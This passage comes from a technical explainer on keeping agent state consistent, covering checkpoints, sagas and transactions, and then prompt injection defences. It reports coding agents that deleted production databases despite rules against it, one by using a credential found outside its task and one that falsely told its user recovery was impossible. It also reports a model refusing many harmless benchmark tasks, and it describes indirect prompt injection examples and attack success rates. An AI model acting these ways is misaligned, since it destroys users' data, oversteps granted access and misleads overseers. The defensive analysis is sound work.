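If several steps run at once and one fails, LangGraph keeps the results of the others and reruns only the failed step. But the checkpoints can lag behind what has already happened. In the fastest setting, LangGraph saves only when the run ends. Even in the safest, the next step can start before the last save is complete, so after a crash, the bank may have processed a payment that LangGraph has no record of. On a new thread, the first step may run before LangGraph has saved anything. If it crashes then, the thread looks exactly like one that never started. LangChain advises developers who need to tell the two apart to record each request in their own database first.

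LangGraph also lets a developer go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. LangChain's *Use time-travel* warns that the steps after the checkpoint run again, including calls to models and outside services, and may give different results. If one of those steps is a card payment, the replay can charge the card a second time. Editing an old checkpoint creates a new branch and keeps the original history.

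Temporal, software that lets long-running programs resume after crashes, handles replay differently. Developers separate the *workflow*, the code that determines the order of the steps, from the *activities*, which handle everything involving the outside world, including calls to models. Temporal writes the result of each activity to an event history. After a crash, it can run the workflow code again from the beginning, but when the code reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal supplies the recorded result instead of calling the model again, so the replay can't change a plan the model has already made.

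Replay works only if the workflow code takes the same steps given the same history. Code that reads the clock directly might book a morning flight in the first run and an evening one in the replay, so Temporal supplies the time from the history too.

Temporal's documentation calls the event history the source of truth for everything that happens in the workflow, but the history is not a reliable record of what happened at the bank. Temporal's *Activity Definition* gives the example of a program that charges a card and crashes just before reporting its success. The history contains no completed charge, so Temporal runs the activity again and the customer may pay twice. An *idempotency key*, a unique label that stays the same on every retry, prevents this. The payment company keeps a list of the keys it has seen and ignores a second request with the same key. Temporal can help generate the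 key, but only the payment company can enforce it, because it holds the business record.

Developers can also combine the two products through Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, which can run LangGraph's steps as Temporal activities. The event history then makes a separate checkpoint database unnecessary. LangGraph's store does not work inside those activities, so memory shared between runs has to move to an outside database. If a step fails after streaming text to the screen, Temporal reruns it from the start without withdrawing the first version, so the user may see the text twice. Temporal suggests labelling each piece of text so that the screen can drop duplicates, or relying on the workflow's final result.

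### From sessions to handles

The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, which servers that offer tools could use to keep track of a client. Under the previous version, a server could give the client a session number to send with every later request. Each of those requests then had to reach the same copy of the server, or all the copies had to share a store of sessions, which made large services awkward to run. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that sessions were optional in that version. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, the maintainers describe removing them as one of the changes developers had requested most.

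A server can still store data between requests. An earlier Model Context Protocol (2026) post uses a shop as an example. The model calls `create_basket`, the server returns a `basket_id`, and the model passes this identifier, called a *handle*, to `add_item`. The basket's contents stay on the server, much like the merchant-held carts described earlier, and the handle is in the model's context window.

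The maintainers prefer this arrangement because the model can see the handles and combine them across tools. It also creates a new source of error, because the model can copy a handle wrongly. If a customer has two baskets open and the model passes the wrong handle, the server will put the tent in the other basket, and no rule will block the change. The server also has to check that a basket belongs to the person asking, or anyone who learns its handle could use it.

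The new version treats confirmations in a similar way. When a server needs an answer from the user, it returns the question with text that encodes its progress. The client sends the text back with the answer, so any copy of the server can continue. In the maintainers' example, the question is whether to delete three files, and the text decodes to a step number and three file names. A client could change those names after the user has agreed, unless the server signs the text or checks it again.

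According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a reply that broke off and must send the request again under a new ID. If the server had already sold a plane ticket when the connection broke, it cannot recognise the repeat by its request ID, so the ticket tool needs its own idempotency key to avoid selling a second ticket.

| | Conversation | Progress of the task | Business record |
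|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | In checkpoints, if the developer includes the messages | In checkpoints | In the developer's database or another company's |
| Temporal | In the recorded inputs and results of model calls | In the event history | In the developer's database or another company's |
| MCP since July 2026 | Left to the application | Left to the application, or behind a task handle in an optional extension | Behind the server's tools, which the model may reach through handles |

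None of the three takes over the business record, so a developer who wants to contain or reverse a wrong booking has to use whatever the booking system provides.

### What a database transaction guarantees

Databases have long handled changes that stop halfway or conflict with each other. A standard transaction has four properties, known by their initials as ACID. Selling a seat on a flight shows what each one does.

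*Atomicity*, the all-or-nothing rule introduced earlier, means that the sale records both the payment and the seat, or neither. *Consistency* means that the sale leaves the data obeying its declared rules, such as one passenger per seat. *Isolation* means that simultaneous sales do not interfere with each other. At the strictest level, the result must be one the database could have reached by handling the sales one at a time. *Durability* means that a committed sale survives a crash.

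One common way to provide isolation is a *lock*. While one transaction holds the lock on a seat, any other transaction that needs to change it has to wait. This causes little trouble when a transaction takes a few thousandths of a second. But an agent may spend minutes between reading that a seat is free and buying it, because it is comparing other flights or waiting for the user to reply. A database can hold a lock for that long, but every other customer who wants the seat would have to wait. If the agent crashed, they would wait until the lock expired. Two agents could also block each other if one had locked the flight, the other had locked the hotel, and each needed both.

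Shorter locks do not solve the problem. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that a lock held for a single tool call leaves the gap between reading and writing unprotected. A lock on the whole workflow covers the gap but makes unrelated tasks wait.

### Selling the last seat twice

Suppose two agents read a record with one seat left. Each plans for a minute, sells the seat to its own customer and writes "0 seats left". The record now shows 0, but two customers have tickets. A validator that rejects negative numbers would accept both writes.

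A *version check* stops the second sale without needing a long lock. The record has a version number, say 7, which rises with every change. Each agent's request sets the seats to 0 and the version to 8, but only if the version is still 7. The first request succeeds. When the second arrives, the version is already 8, so the database changes nothing and reports a conflict. The second agent then has to read the record again. It finds no seats left and can look for another flight.

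The database has to check the version and write the change in one operation. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues tested a program that checks the version first and writes separately. When they made another change arrive between the two steps, the program made unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, as often as a program with no check.

They also found a weakness in letting the model supply the version number. They took 3,456 changes proposed by three small open models for tasks such as restarting a job or granting access, and replayed them under different checks. Unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of decisions when the check used the version number the model had written, and in none when it used the number the surrounding program had recorded when it supplied the data.

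One of the models, Phi-4-mini, miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its proposals. In the seat example, the first sale raised the version to 8, so if the second agent wrote 8 by mistake, the check would pass and the airline would sell the seat again. The other two models copied the number much more reliably, and stronger models probably would too, but a program that already has the number doesn't need a model to supply it.

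Version checks can also be too strict. If a clerk adds a note to the flight's record, the version rises and the next sale fails even though a seat is free. In Zheng and colleagues' database tests, the version check blocked the action in 80% of cases where the intervening change was harmless. That figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so the rate could be much higher or lower in a real service. A check on the facts that matter, such as "sell only if a seat is left", blocked none of these harmless cases and still caught every hazard that its conditions covered. It missed all five of the tested hazards that its conditions did not cover, as incomplete validators do in mixed designs.

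Half of the version checks took 0.10 milliseconds or less, so a lock held through one minute of reasoning would tie up the record about 600,000 times as long. An agent that fails a version check has to plan again. If twenty agents compete for one seat, nineteen will have made plans they can't use. An airline can reduce this waste by letting an agent reserve a seat for ten minutes. The reservation works like a lock, but the airline sets a price or time limit for it.

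### A trip that fails halfway

A version check is enough when one database holds everything that has to change together. But a trip usually involves several companies, which are unlikely to share a transaction.

Suppose a customer needs a flight, a hotel and a car. The agent books the flight for 400 dollars and the hotel for 300, but no car is available. The trip is useless without one, so the agent takes compensating actions in reverse order. It first cancels the hotel, which charges a 30-dollar fee, and then the flight, which is fully refundable.

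| Step | Payment or refund | Customer has spent |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | 400 paid | 400 |
| Book the hotel | 300 paid | 700 |
| Book the car | Fails | 700 |
| Cancel the hotel | 270 refunded | 430 |
| Cancel the flight | 400 refunded | 30 |

The customer now has no trip and has lost 30 dollars. Nobody else could book the hotel room for a few minutes either, because compensation provides no isolation. A database transaction would have avoided both effects. The agent could have avoided the fee by booking the car first, so the order of the steps deserves as much thought as the code for undoing them. The agent should also ask before it cancels, since some customers would rather keep the trip and take a taxi.

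Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this pattern in 1987 and called it a *saga*. A saga divides a long job into small transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁. In the trip example, if T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, March 2025) applies sagas to groups of language-model agents. In its travel example, models draft an itinerary within a 5,000-dollar budget, the user approves it, and the system then makes five bookings in order, each with a cancellation defined in advance. SagaLLM stores the details of each booking, a log of what each agent did and why, and a graph of which steps depend on which. If the train from Berlin to Cologne becomes unavailable, the agents can use the graph to find the bookings that depended on it and replan that part of the trip.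 Separate models with very short prompts check the plans, because a model with a long history in its prompt tends to lose track of early constraints.

Chang and Geng tested four planning problems against Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1, all of them now old. In one problem, three friends are driving from an airport to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. The correct new journey time depends on how far they have already come:

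new time = time elapsed + 3 × time remaining

The drive normally takes 40 minutes. If the friends have been on the road for 10 minutes when the alert arrives, the remaining 30 minutes take three times as long, so the journey takes 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. DeepSeek R1 instead planned for the driver, Pat, to leave for the airport at 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. A system with a fixed log of past events could reject this plan because the plan changes a past event.

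The example gives a good reason to keep such a log outside the model, but it is weak evidence for SagaLLM as a whole. Chang and Geng describe individual schedules and report no success rates or repeated trials. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but o1's plan also got everyone to the wedding on time. None of the four problems involved making or cancelling a booking, so the experiments did not test the compensating actions SagaLLM is named for.

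### Holding back what cannot be undone

If the agent also emails the customer's colleagues to announce the trip, no compensating action can take the message back. Atomix, the system from Mohammadi and colleagues, makes the reservations at once and cancels them if a later step fails. But it holds the email in a queue, notifies the agent that the message is waiting, and sends it only when the whole transaction commits. If the flight booking fails, Atomix discards the email. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes staging irreversible actions and checking the whole sequence before releasing them.

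In one test, Atomix sent all 500 emails that should go out and none of the 500 that should not. In a test of fault recovery, GPT-4.1 worked on 30 simulated retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing in some way. With Atomix, 17 tasks (57%) succeeded and left no stray or duplicate changes. Restarting from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 (53%). Several other methods, including sagas without the rest of Atomix's machinery, managed at most 7%.

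Atomix depends on developers to describe their tools correctly. If someone marks the email tool as reversible, the message goes out at once. If a tool's description omits a record that the tool changes, Atomix will not detect when two agents conflict over that record. Atomix also has no automatic remedy when a transaction has released one irreversible action and the next one fails, or when the hotel's website rejects the cancellation. It can only report the leftover change to a person.

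### Keeping failed attempts out of later steps

A failed attempt can also leave errors in an agent's own memory. If the agent analyses a spreadsheet wrongly, notices and tries again, the wrong table may still be in its working folder and the wrong reasoning in its context window. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the four ACID properties to cover this. Atomicity applies to a whole cycle of exploring data, running code and checking the result. Consistency requires the committed result to fit the task and the evidence, though the agent no longer has to take the same steps each time. Isolation covers prompts, memory and working files as well as database records. Durability means that the committed result and its supporting evidence outlast the conversation.

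The program lets a model explore the data without changing it, then write and run code. If the checks pass, the program commits the result. Otherwise it discards the new files, keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory and tries again, up to twice.

One of the checks uses a second, very small model to estimate whether the code rests on the evidence. It calculates a confidence score from the probability pᵢ that the small model gives to each of the n tokens in a piece of code:

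confidence = exp((1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36 = 0.6. The program calculates the score with and without the findings from the exploration in the prompt. If the score barely changes, the code probably does not depend on the findings, and the program requests another attempt.

Sun and colleagues tested their system on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks. With Qwen3.5 as the underlying model, it scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the same model. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the lead was smaller, at 77.4% to 74.2%, and the cost rose from 12 cents to 61 cents. To find what caused the improvement, the researchers removed features and reran the tasks on environmental data, one of the six subject areas.

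| System, with Qwen3.5 | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the transaction features | 65.2% | 62,000 |
| Claude Code, majority answer of three runs | 75.2% | 1,121,000 |
| Full system, but failed attempts stay in memory and files | 78.3% | 333,000 |
| Full system | 90.0% | 444,000 |

Discarding failed attempts added 11.7 points, and using far more tokens on repeated runs of Claude Code did not make up the difference. This is evidence that isolation improves an agent's work as well as protecting a database. But the tasks involved only files the program could discard. Sun and colleagues did not test bookings, payments or several agents competing for the same record. Their system also judges a result partly by asking models whether it looks well supported.

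### How a wrong entry spreads

Later steps build on a wrong entry, as with the overcharged rope. Suppose a planning agent records a 300-dollar hotel as costing 30 dollars. The budget now shows 270 dollars more than is really left, so a budget agent approves a more expensive flight. Correcting the hotel price afterwards does not cancel the flight.

Wang (2026) measured this kind of spread in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*. Wang calls the cause a *persistent semantic entity*, a setting or tool that stays registered under a name after the step that created it ends. For example, one agent registers a tool called `normalize_data` that writes the year first in dates, and another agent calls it expecting the month first. An ordinary log shows a successful tool call, but the second agent's analysis is wrong.

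In one experiment, Wang planted false or unwanted content in a chain of four agents (a planner, an executor, a specialist and a validator). The share of outputs affected rose from 40% to 75% along the chain, so including an agent called a validator was evidently not enough to stop the spread. Adding a check between agents that compared their output with reference answers from before the planting blocked the spread completely, but few real systems have such answers.

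How long the planted content lasted depended on its type. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, an unwanted preference or instruction still affected every reply after ten turns of unrelated conversation. The model rejected a planted claim that Lyon is the capital of France, presumably because it had learned otherwise in training. Two versions of Qwen2.5 kept repeating planted facts. A hotel price is more like a preference than like the capital of France, because a model can't learn the right figure from training.

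Models were also poor at finding the problem themselves. Asking a model to review its answer in the same conversation reduced the effect by at most 45% and sometimes made it worse. A fresh call without the earlier conversation did better, with a median reduction of 36.5% across eight models. Wang planted the content in artificial tasks, so these figures do not measure how often an accidental error spreads in a working system. The results do suggest that reversing the first wrong entry is rarely enough. Someone also has to find every later step that read it, which is much easier if the system has recorded those dependencies, as SagaLLM and Atomix do.

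### Valid commits of the wrong request

Transaction systems can commit a change correctly even when it isn't what the user asked for. Suppose a customer asks for a flight on Friday and the model books one on Saturday. The airline has a seat, the card payment succeeds and the database commits the sale with all four ACID properties intact. Because no step failed, a saga would not undo the booking, and the idempotency key only prevents a duplicate. The agent can cancel the ticket once somebody notices the mistake, but the refund may be smaller by then.

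Transaction systems mostly leave it to others to judge whether a change makes sense. Mohammadi and colleagues let developers attach their own check before a commit, but do not claim to make that judgment themselves. Asking the customer is often the most reliable check. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomes the new way of requesting confirmations because it lets the company's tools ask the user before starting a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

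An agent can hold back a booking confirmation until the transaction commits, because it does not need an answer. It cannot hold back a message when a later step depends on the reply. For example, if the agent cannot choose a flight until a hotel says by email whether a guest can arrive at 3 a.m., it has to send the question before the transaction ends. The developer then has to treat the email as a separate commit and check the recipient and text before it is sent.

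## Persuasion, prompt injection and destructive actions

The model that booked a Saturday flight for a customer who wanted Friday made that mistake without anyone trying to trick it. Players, customers and strangers can also mislead a model on purpose, and the damage then depends on what the model can change.

Suppose the player with 30 gold insists that the merchant promised the 40-gold sword as a gift. If the model accepts this claim, it can hand over the sword when it holds the state itself or when a validator checks only the balance. If the engine's only function is `buy(sword)`, the purchase will still fail because the player has too little gold. But if the engine also offers `add_item`, as the Labyrinth game did, the model can use it to give the player the sword without a purchase.

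### A judge that players can argue with

Some developers use a second model as the validator. *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a model resists persuasion. The program runs short adventures under simplified Dungeons & Dragons rules. One model is the game master, and another, the judge, reads whatever a player types before the game master does. The judge also receives the character's description, what the character can see and the current game state. It answers some questions about them, then either passes the text on or rejects it with a reason.

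The researchers took forbidden actions, such as opening a chest from two squares away, and argued for them in 11 ways, including begging, flattery, jokes, urgency and false claims about the rules. They wrote 10 prompts for each kind of persuasion and ran each prompt 20 times, for 2,200 decisions per model. The four models were Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Small and GPT-4o-mini, all old or small by late 2026.

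The judges rejected most of the attempts, but Llama 3.3 accepted them much more often than Gemma 2 did, even though Llama is nearly eight times as large. So a developer can't assume that a larger model will be a stricter judge.

Nine experienced players also tried the game and filled in a questionnaire. All nine had seen the judge reject an action, and six thought the rejections were mostly legitimate. Six also found the checks easy or fairly easy to bypass, even though most of the nine had played fairly. Berlaimont and colleagues conclude that the judge is robust, which is too generous given these answers. Their automated test scored each prompt separately, whereas a player can reword a refused request and try again. But the questionnaire doesn't show how often anyone succeeded, and nine people are a small sample.

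The judge also refused actions it should have allowed. When a female character wanted to leave the group and explore, it replied that she was a girl and should not explore the dungeon alone. It allowed a male character to do the same. In another game, it stopped a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts are not physical.

Coded rules would have avoided some of these errors. CriticaLLM's program already divides its maps into squares and places the chests on them, so a few lines of code could measure the distance to a chest and block the action if the chest is too far away. A rule about leaving the group would treat men and women alike unless a programmer had deliberately written it to treat them differently.

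But a distance rule would also stop a character with a long hook or a spell for moving objects, unless a programmer had allowed for them. It would not apply to a player who breaks the chest open with an arrow from across the room. Players cannot get past a coded rule by persuasion, but they can look for actions it does not cover.

### Instructions hidden in data

The judge in CriticaLLM can at least distinguish the player's text from other text. An agent that shops or answers email also reads text from strangers. In a *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them as if they came from its user or developer. Researchers call it *indirect* when the instructions arrive through a web page, an email or a document. For example, a product review might include an instruction for shopping agents to order ten of the product. A customer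 who asked only for a summary of the reviews may never see it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the attack works because a model receives the customer's request and the review as one stream of tokens, with no dependable boundary between them. Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, where text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the text separately. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection in the same way, because a language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions.

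Training has made models much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

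Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. If one version of a trick fails, the next often will too, which lowers the overall chance, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, which raises it.

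In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organisation, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. It recommends concentrating on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

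### Deciding on the actions before reading the text

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this advice into the principle that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees, so they describe six ways to build agents that can do less.

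| Pattern | How it works | What misleading text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Lead the model to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly sorted |
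| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Distort the answer that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Affect whatever the model did before the removal |

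Rasa's command generator is close to the first pattern. The last pattern deals with persuasion by the user. In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a car and tries to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software then deletes the customer's message. The model writes its reply from the query results alone, so the plea for a discount cannot influence the reply.

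CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model pattern with code. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works and measure what it costs. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find the arrival time in the hotel's email and add it to a calendar. A planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

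```
text = read_email("hotel")
time = reader_model("find the arrival time", text)
add_to_calendar("Hotel", time)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. The reader model receives the email but has no tools. If the email also contains an instruction to cancel the flight, the flight stays booked because the program has no step for cancelling it. The software also tracks where each value came from, so a developer can add policies such as never sending private data to someone who has no right to read it.

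The email can still cause a wrong calendar entry by giving a false time. It can also influence a choice that the program leaves open. If the customer had asked the agent to cancel the hotel only if cancellation was free, the program would include a cancellation step, and a false statement in the email could trigger it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*. CaMeL permits it because the customer's request already allowed for cancelling.

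### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where a coordinating agent hands parts of a task to specialists. Their benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel. To measure security, they also ran each model and setup on 949 cases that contained a prompt injection.

The researchers found that protecting each agent separately was not enough, because one agent could read untrusted text and pass it to another as part of an instruction, which the second agent would trust. They prevented this with Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

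| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With Multi-CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 54% | 53% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 25% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 27% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 7% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL in each agent, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. With Multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded. But the older models completed less than half as many tasks as they otherwise could.

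Fable 5 scored low because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they looked like a security test. It completed 91% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without help, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent on this benchmark. It still reduced the share of tasks the model completed by 13 to 21 percentage points. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak, since the public competition found successful attacks against every model. CaMeL's protection also doesn't depend on the planning model recognising a trick, because that model never sees the text that contains it.

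Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program continued as if it had received the requested data.

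A second benchmark, with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, gave similar results. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues see a trend towards smaller losses for more capable models. GPT-5.5 fits this trend, with a loss of 5 points, but Fable 5 lost 21, more than the much older GPT-4.1. The researchers ran every test without security policies, which would probably have blocked additional legitimate tasks.

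Researchers disagree about how complete CaMeL's protection is. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates it as fully enforcing control over both instructions and data flow. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that such a guarantee covers only what the software tracks, and gives two examples where CaMeL's tracking falls short. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept one of these objections, that a value can keep a "trusted" label even though untrusted data determined whether the program changed it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw. A programmer can fix it, but until then CaMeL is another coded rule with a gap.

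Some tasks don't fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the idea to agents that operate a computer screen, gives the example of tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. If a customer tells an agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email.

### The nine-second deletion

A model can also do great damage when nobody is attacking it. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that customers depend on. PocketOS's founder described the incident the next day in a post on X (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

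The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when a login credential did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. Deletion required an access token, a long password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletion. The agent sent one request, which deleted the volume within nine seconds.

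Railway kept the backups that PocketOS could see in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company went on billing some newer customers whose accounts were missing from the restored database.

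Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both accounts could be partly right, since a token limited to one project might still have allowed every operation inside it. They agree that the token the agent found could delete the production volume, which is the most important point here.

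The data turned out to be recoverable. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it restored the database within 30 minutes of its chief executive's contact with Crane, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. (One sentence in that report wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product.)

Railway already had a rule that could have prevented most of the harm, but its developers had applied it to only one of the two routes to the data. When a person deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing the data, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. The older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one.

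Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without permission. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The list is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model generates a plausible explanation on request just as it generates any other text. But it does suggest that the rules were in the prompt and did not stop the agent.

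### Deletions at Replit and elsewhere

Something similar had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent made changes anyway.

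The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked. The database and its recovery function were in order, but the model had described them incorrectly. An agent's report on its own mistake can be as unreliable as anything else it writes, so a person dealing with a deletion should check the real system before giving up on the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from production ones. Replit also improved its recovery tools and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes restrict what the agent can do or make its actions easier to undo, and none depends on the agent following an instruction.

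Deletions have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, writes that in October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that the agent had access to the production server. These cases came to light because they went badly, so they can't show how often agents delete something important.

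### Keeping the record outside the model is only half the protection

At PocketOS and Replit, the authoritative state was in an ordinary database outside the model. This prevents state drift, so a reservation remains in the database even if the model forgets it. But it does not protect against a model that can send the database a valid command to delete everything. Railway's system confirmed that the token allowed the deletion and carried it out, as it would have for a person.

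The notation from the start makes the difference clear. Let A_m be the set of actions that the model's functions and credentials allow. From the state s, one action by the model can lead to any state in the set

{T(s, a) : a ∈ A_m}

The NCSC's advice, in effect, is to judge a design by the worst state in this set. If A_m contains only `buy`, the worst a misled model can do is spend the player's 30 gold on something useless. If it contains `set_gold`, any balance is possible. If it contains a command that deletes the volume, the set includes an empty record. Moving the data to a better database doesn't change which states are possible. To change them, the developer has to remove actions from A_m or change what T does with them.

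Narrower tokens remove actions the agent could take. A token that could only manage web addresses would have left the PocketOS agent unable to delete anything, whatever its reasoning. A delay changes T so that a deletion only marks the volume and the data survives for 48 hours. Existing scripts keep working, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. Neither measure would catch a balance that is wrong but plausible. That error needs the permission and rule checks on individual changes described earlier, or a compensating action afterwards.

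Crane also wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. His first suggestion, typing the name of the volume, would not meet that standard, because an agent can type. A text message to a person's phone would be safer, as would an email if the agent can't read the inbox. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so a system that asks about every small change can give less protection than one that asks only about deletions.

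A_m is hard to specify for a coding agent, because the agent can run almost any command. Nobody at PocketOS had given the agent a tool for deleting volumes, but it assembled one from a token on the disk and a general ability to send requests over the internet. Software that checks only a list of approved tools would not have detected that combination. *Kairos* (2026) describes this gap in FORGE, a system that checks agents' actions but does not cover the effects of shell commands. *Kairos* also cites research that recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits at the level of the whole system. In practice, that means counting every credential the agent can reach, including those that nobody meant to give it.

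Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. The user chooses which projects the agent may manage. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. An agent with permission to manage the production project could still mistake it for the test project and use its permitted tools to change the wrong settings.

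## Logs, replay and liability when accounts conflict

The car rental companies could rebuild the bookings they lost in the PocketOS deletion because other systems held separate records of the same events. Anyone investigating a dispute also needs separate records, because they did not witness the events.

Suppose a customer returns a 120-dollar tent to an online shop. The shop's assistant tells the customer that it has refunded the money, but the ledger shows no refund. An investigator would want to know whether any money moved, and why the assistant wrote that it had.

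### Rebuilding a state from its log

An event log lets the investigator work out the state at any point in the past, by applying each event e to the state s before it:

s_n = Apply(s_{n−1}, e_n)

A system that treats the log as the source of its state in this way is *event-sourced*. A complete log for the tent would look like this.

| Event | Who has the tent | Customer's money held by the shop |
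|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer buys the tent | Customer | 120 |
| 2. Customer returns the tent | Shop | 120 |
| 3. Shop refunds the customer | Shop | 0 |

In the dispute, the log stops after the second event. The rebuilt state shows the shop with both the tent and the 120 dollars.

If the system also stored a hash of each state, a mismatch during the rebuild means somebody has changed the data or a newer version of the program applies the events differently. The first mismatch shows where to look. The log entries can also form a *hash chain*, where each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If somebody inserts a refund between two old entries, the later hashes no longer match.

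### Recording the model's calls

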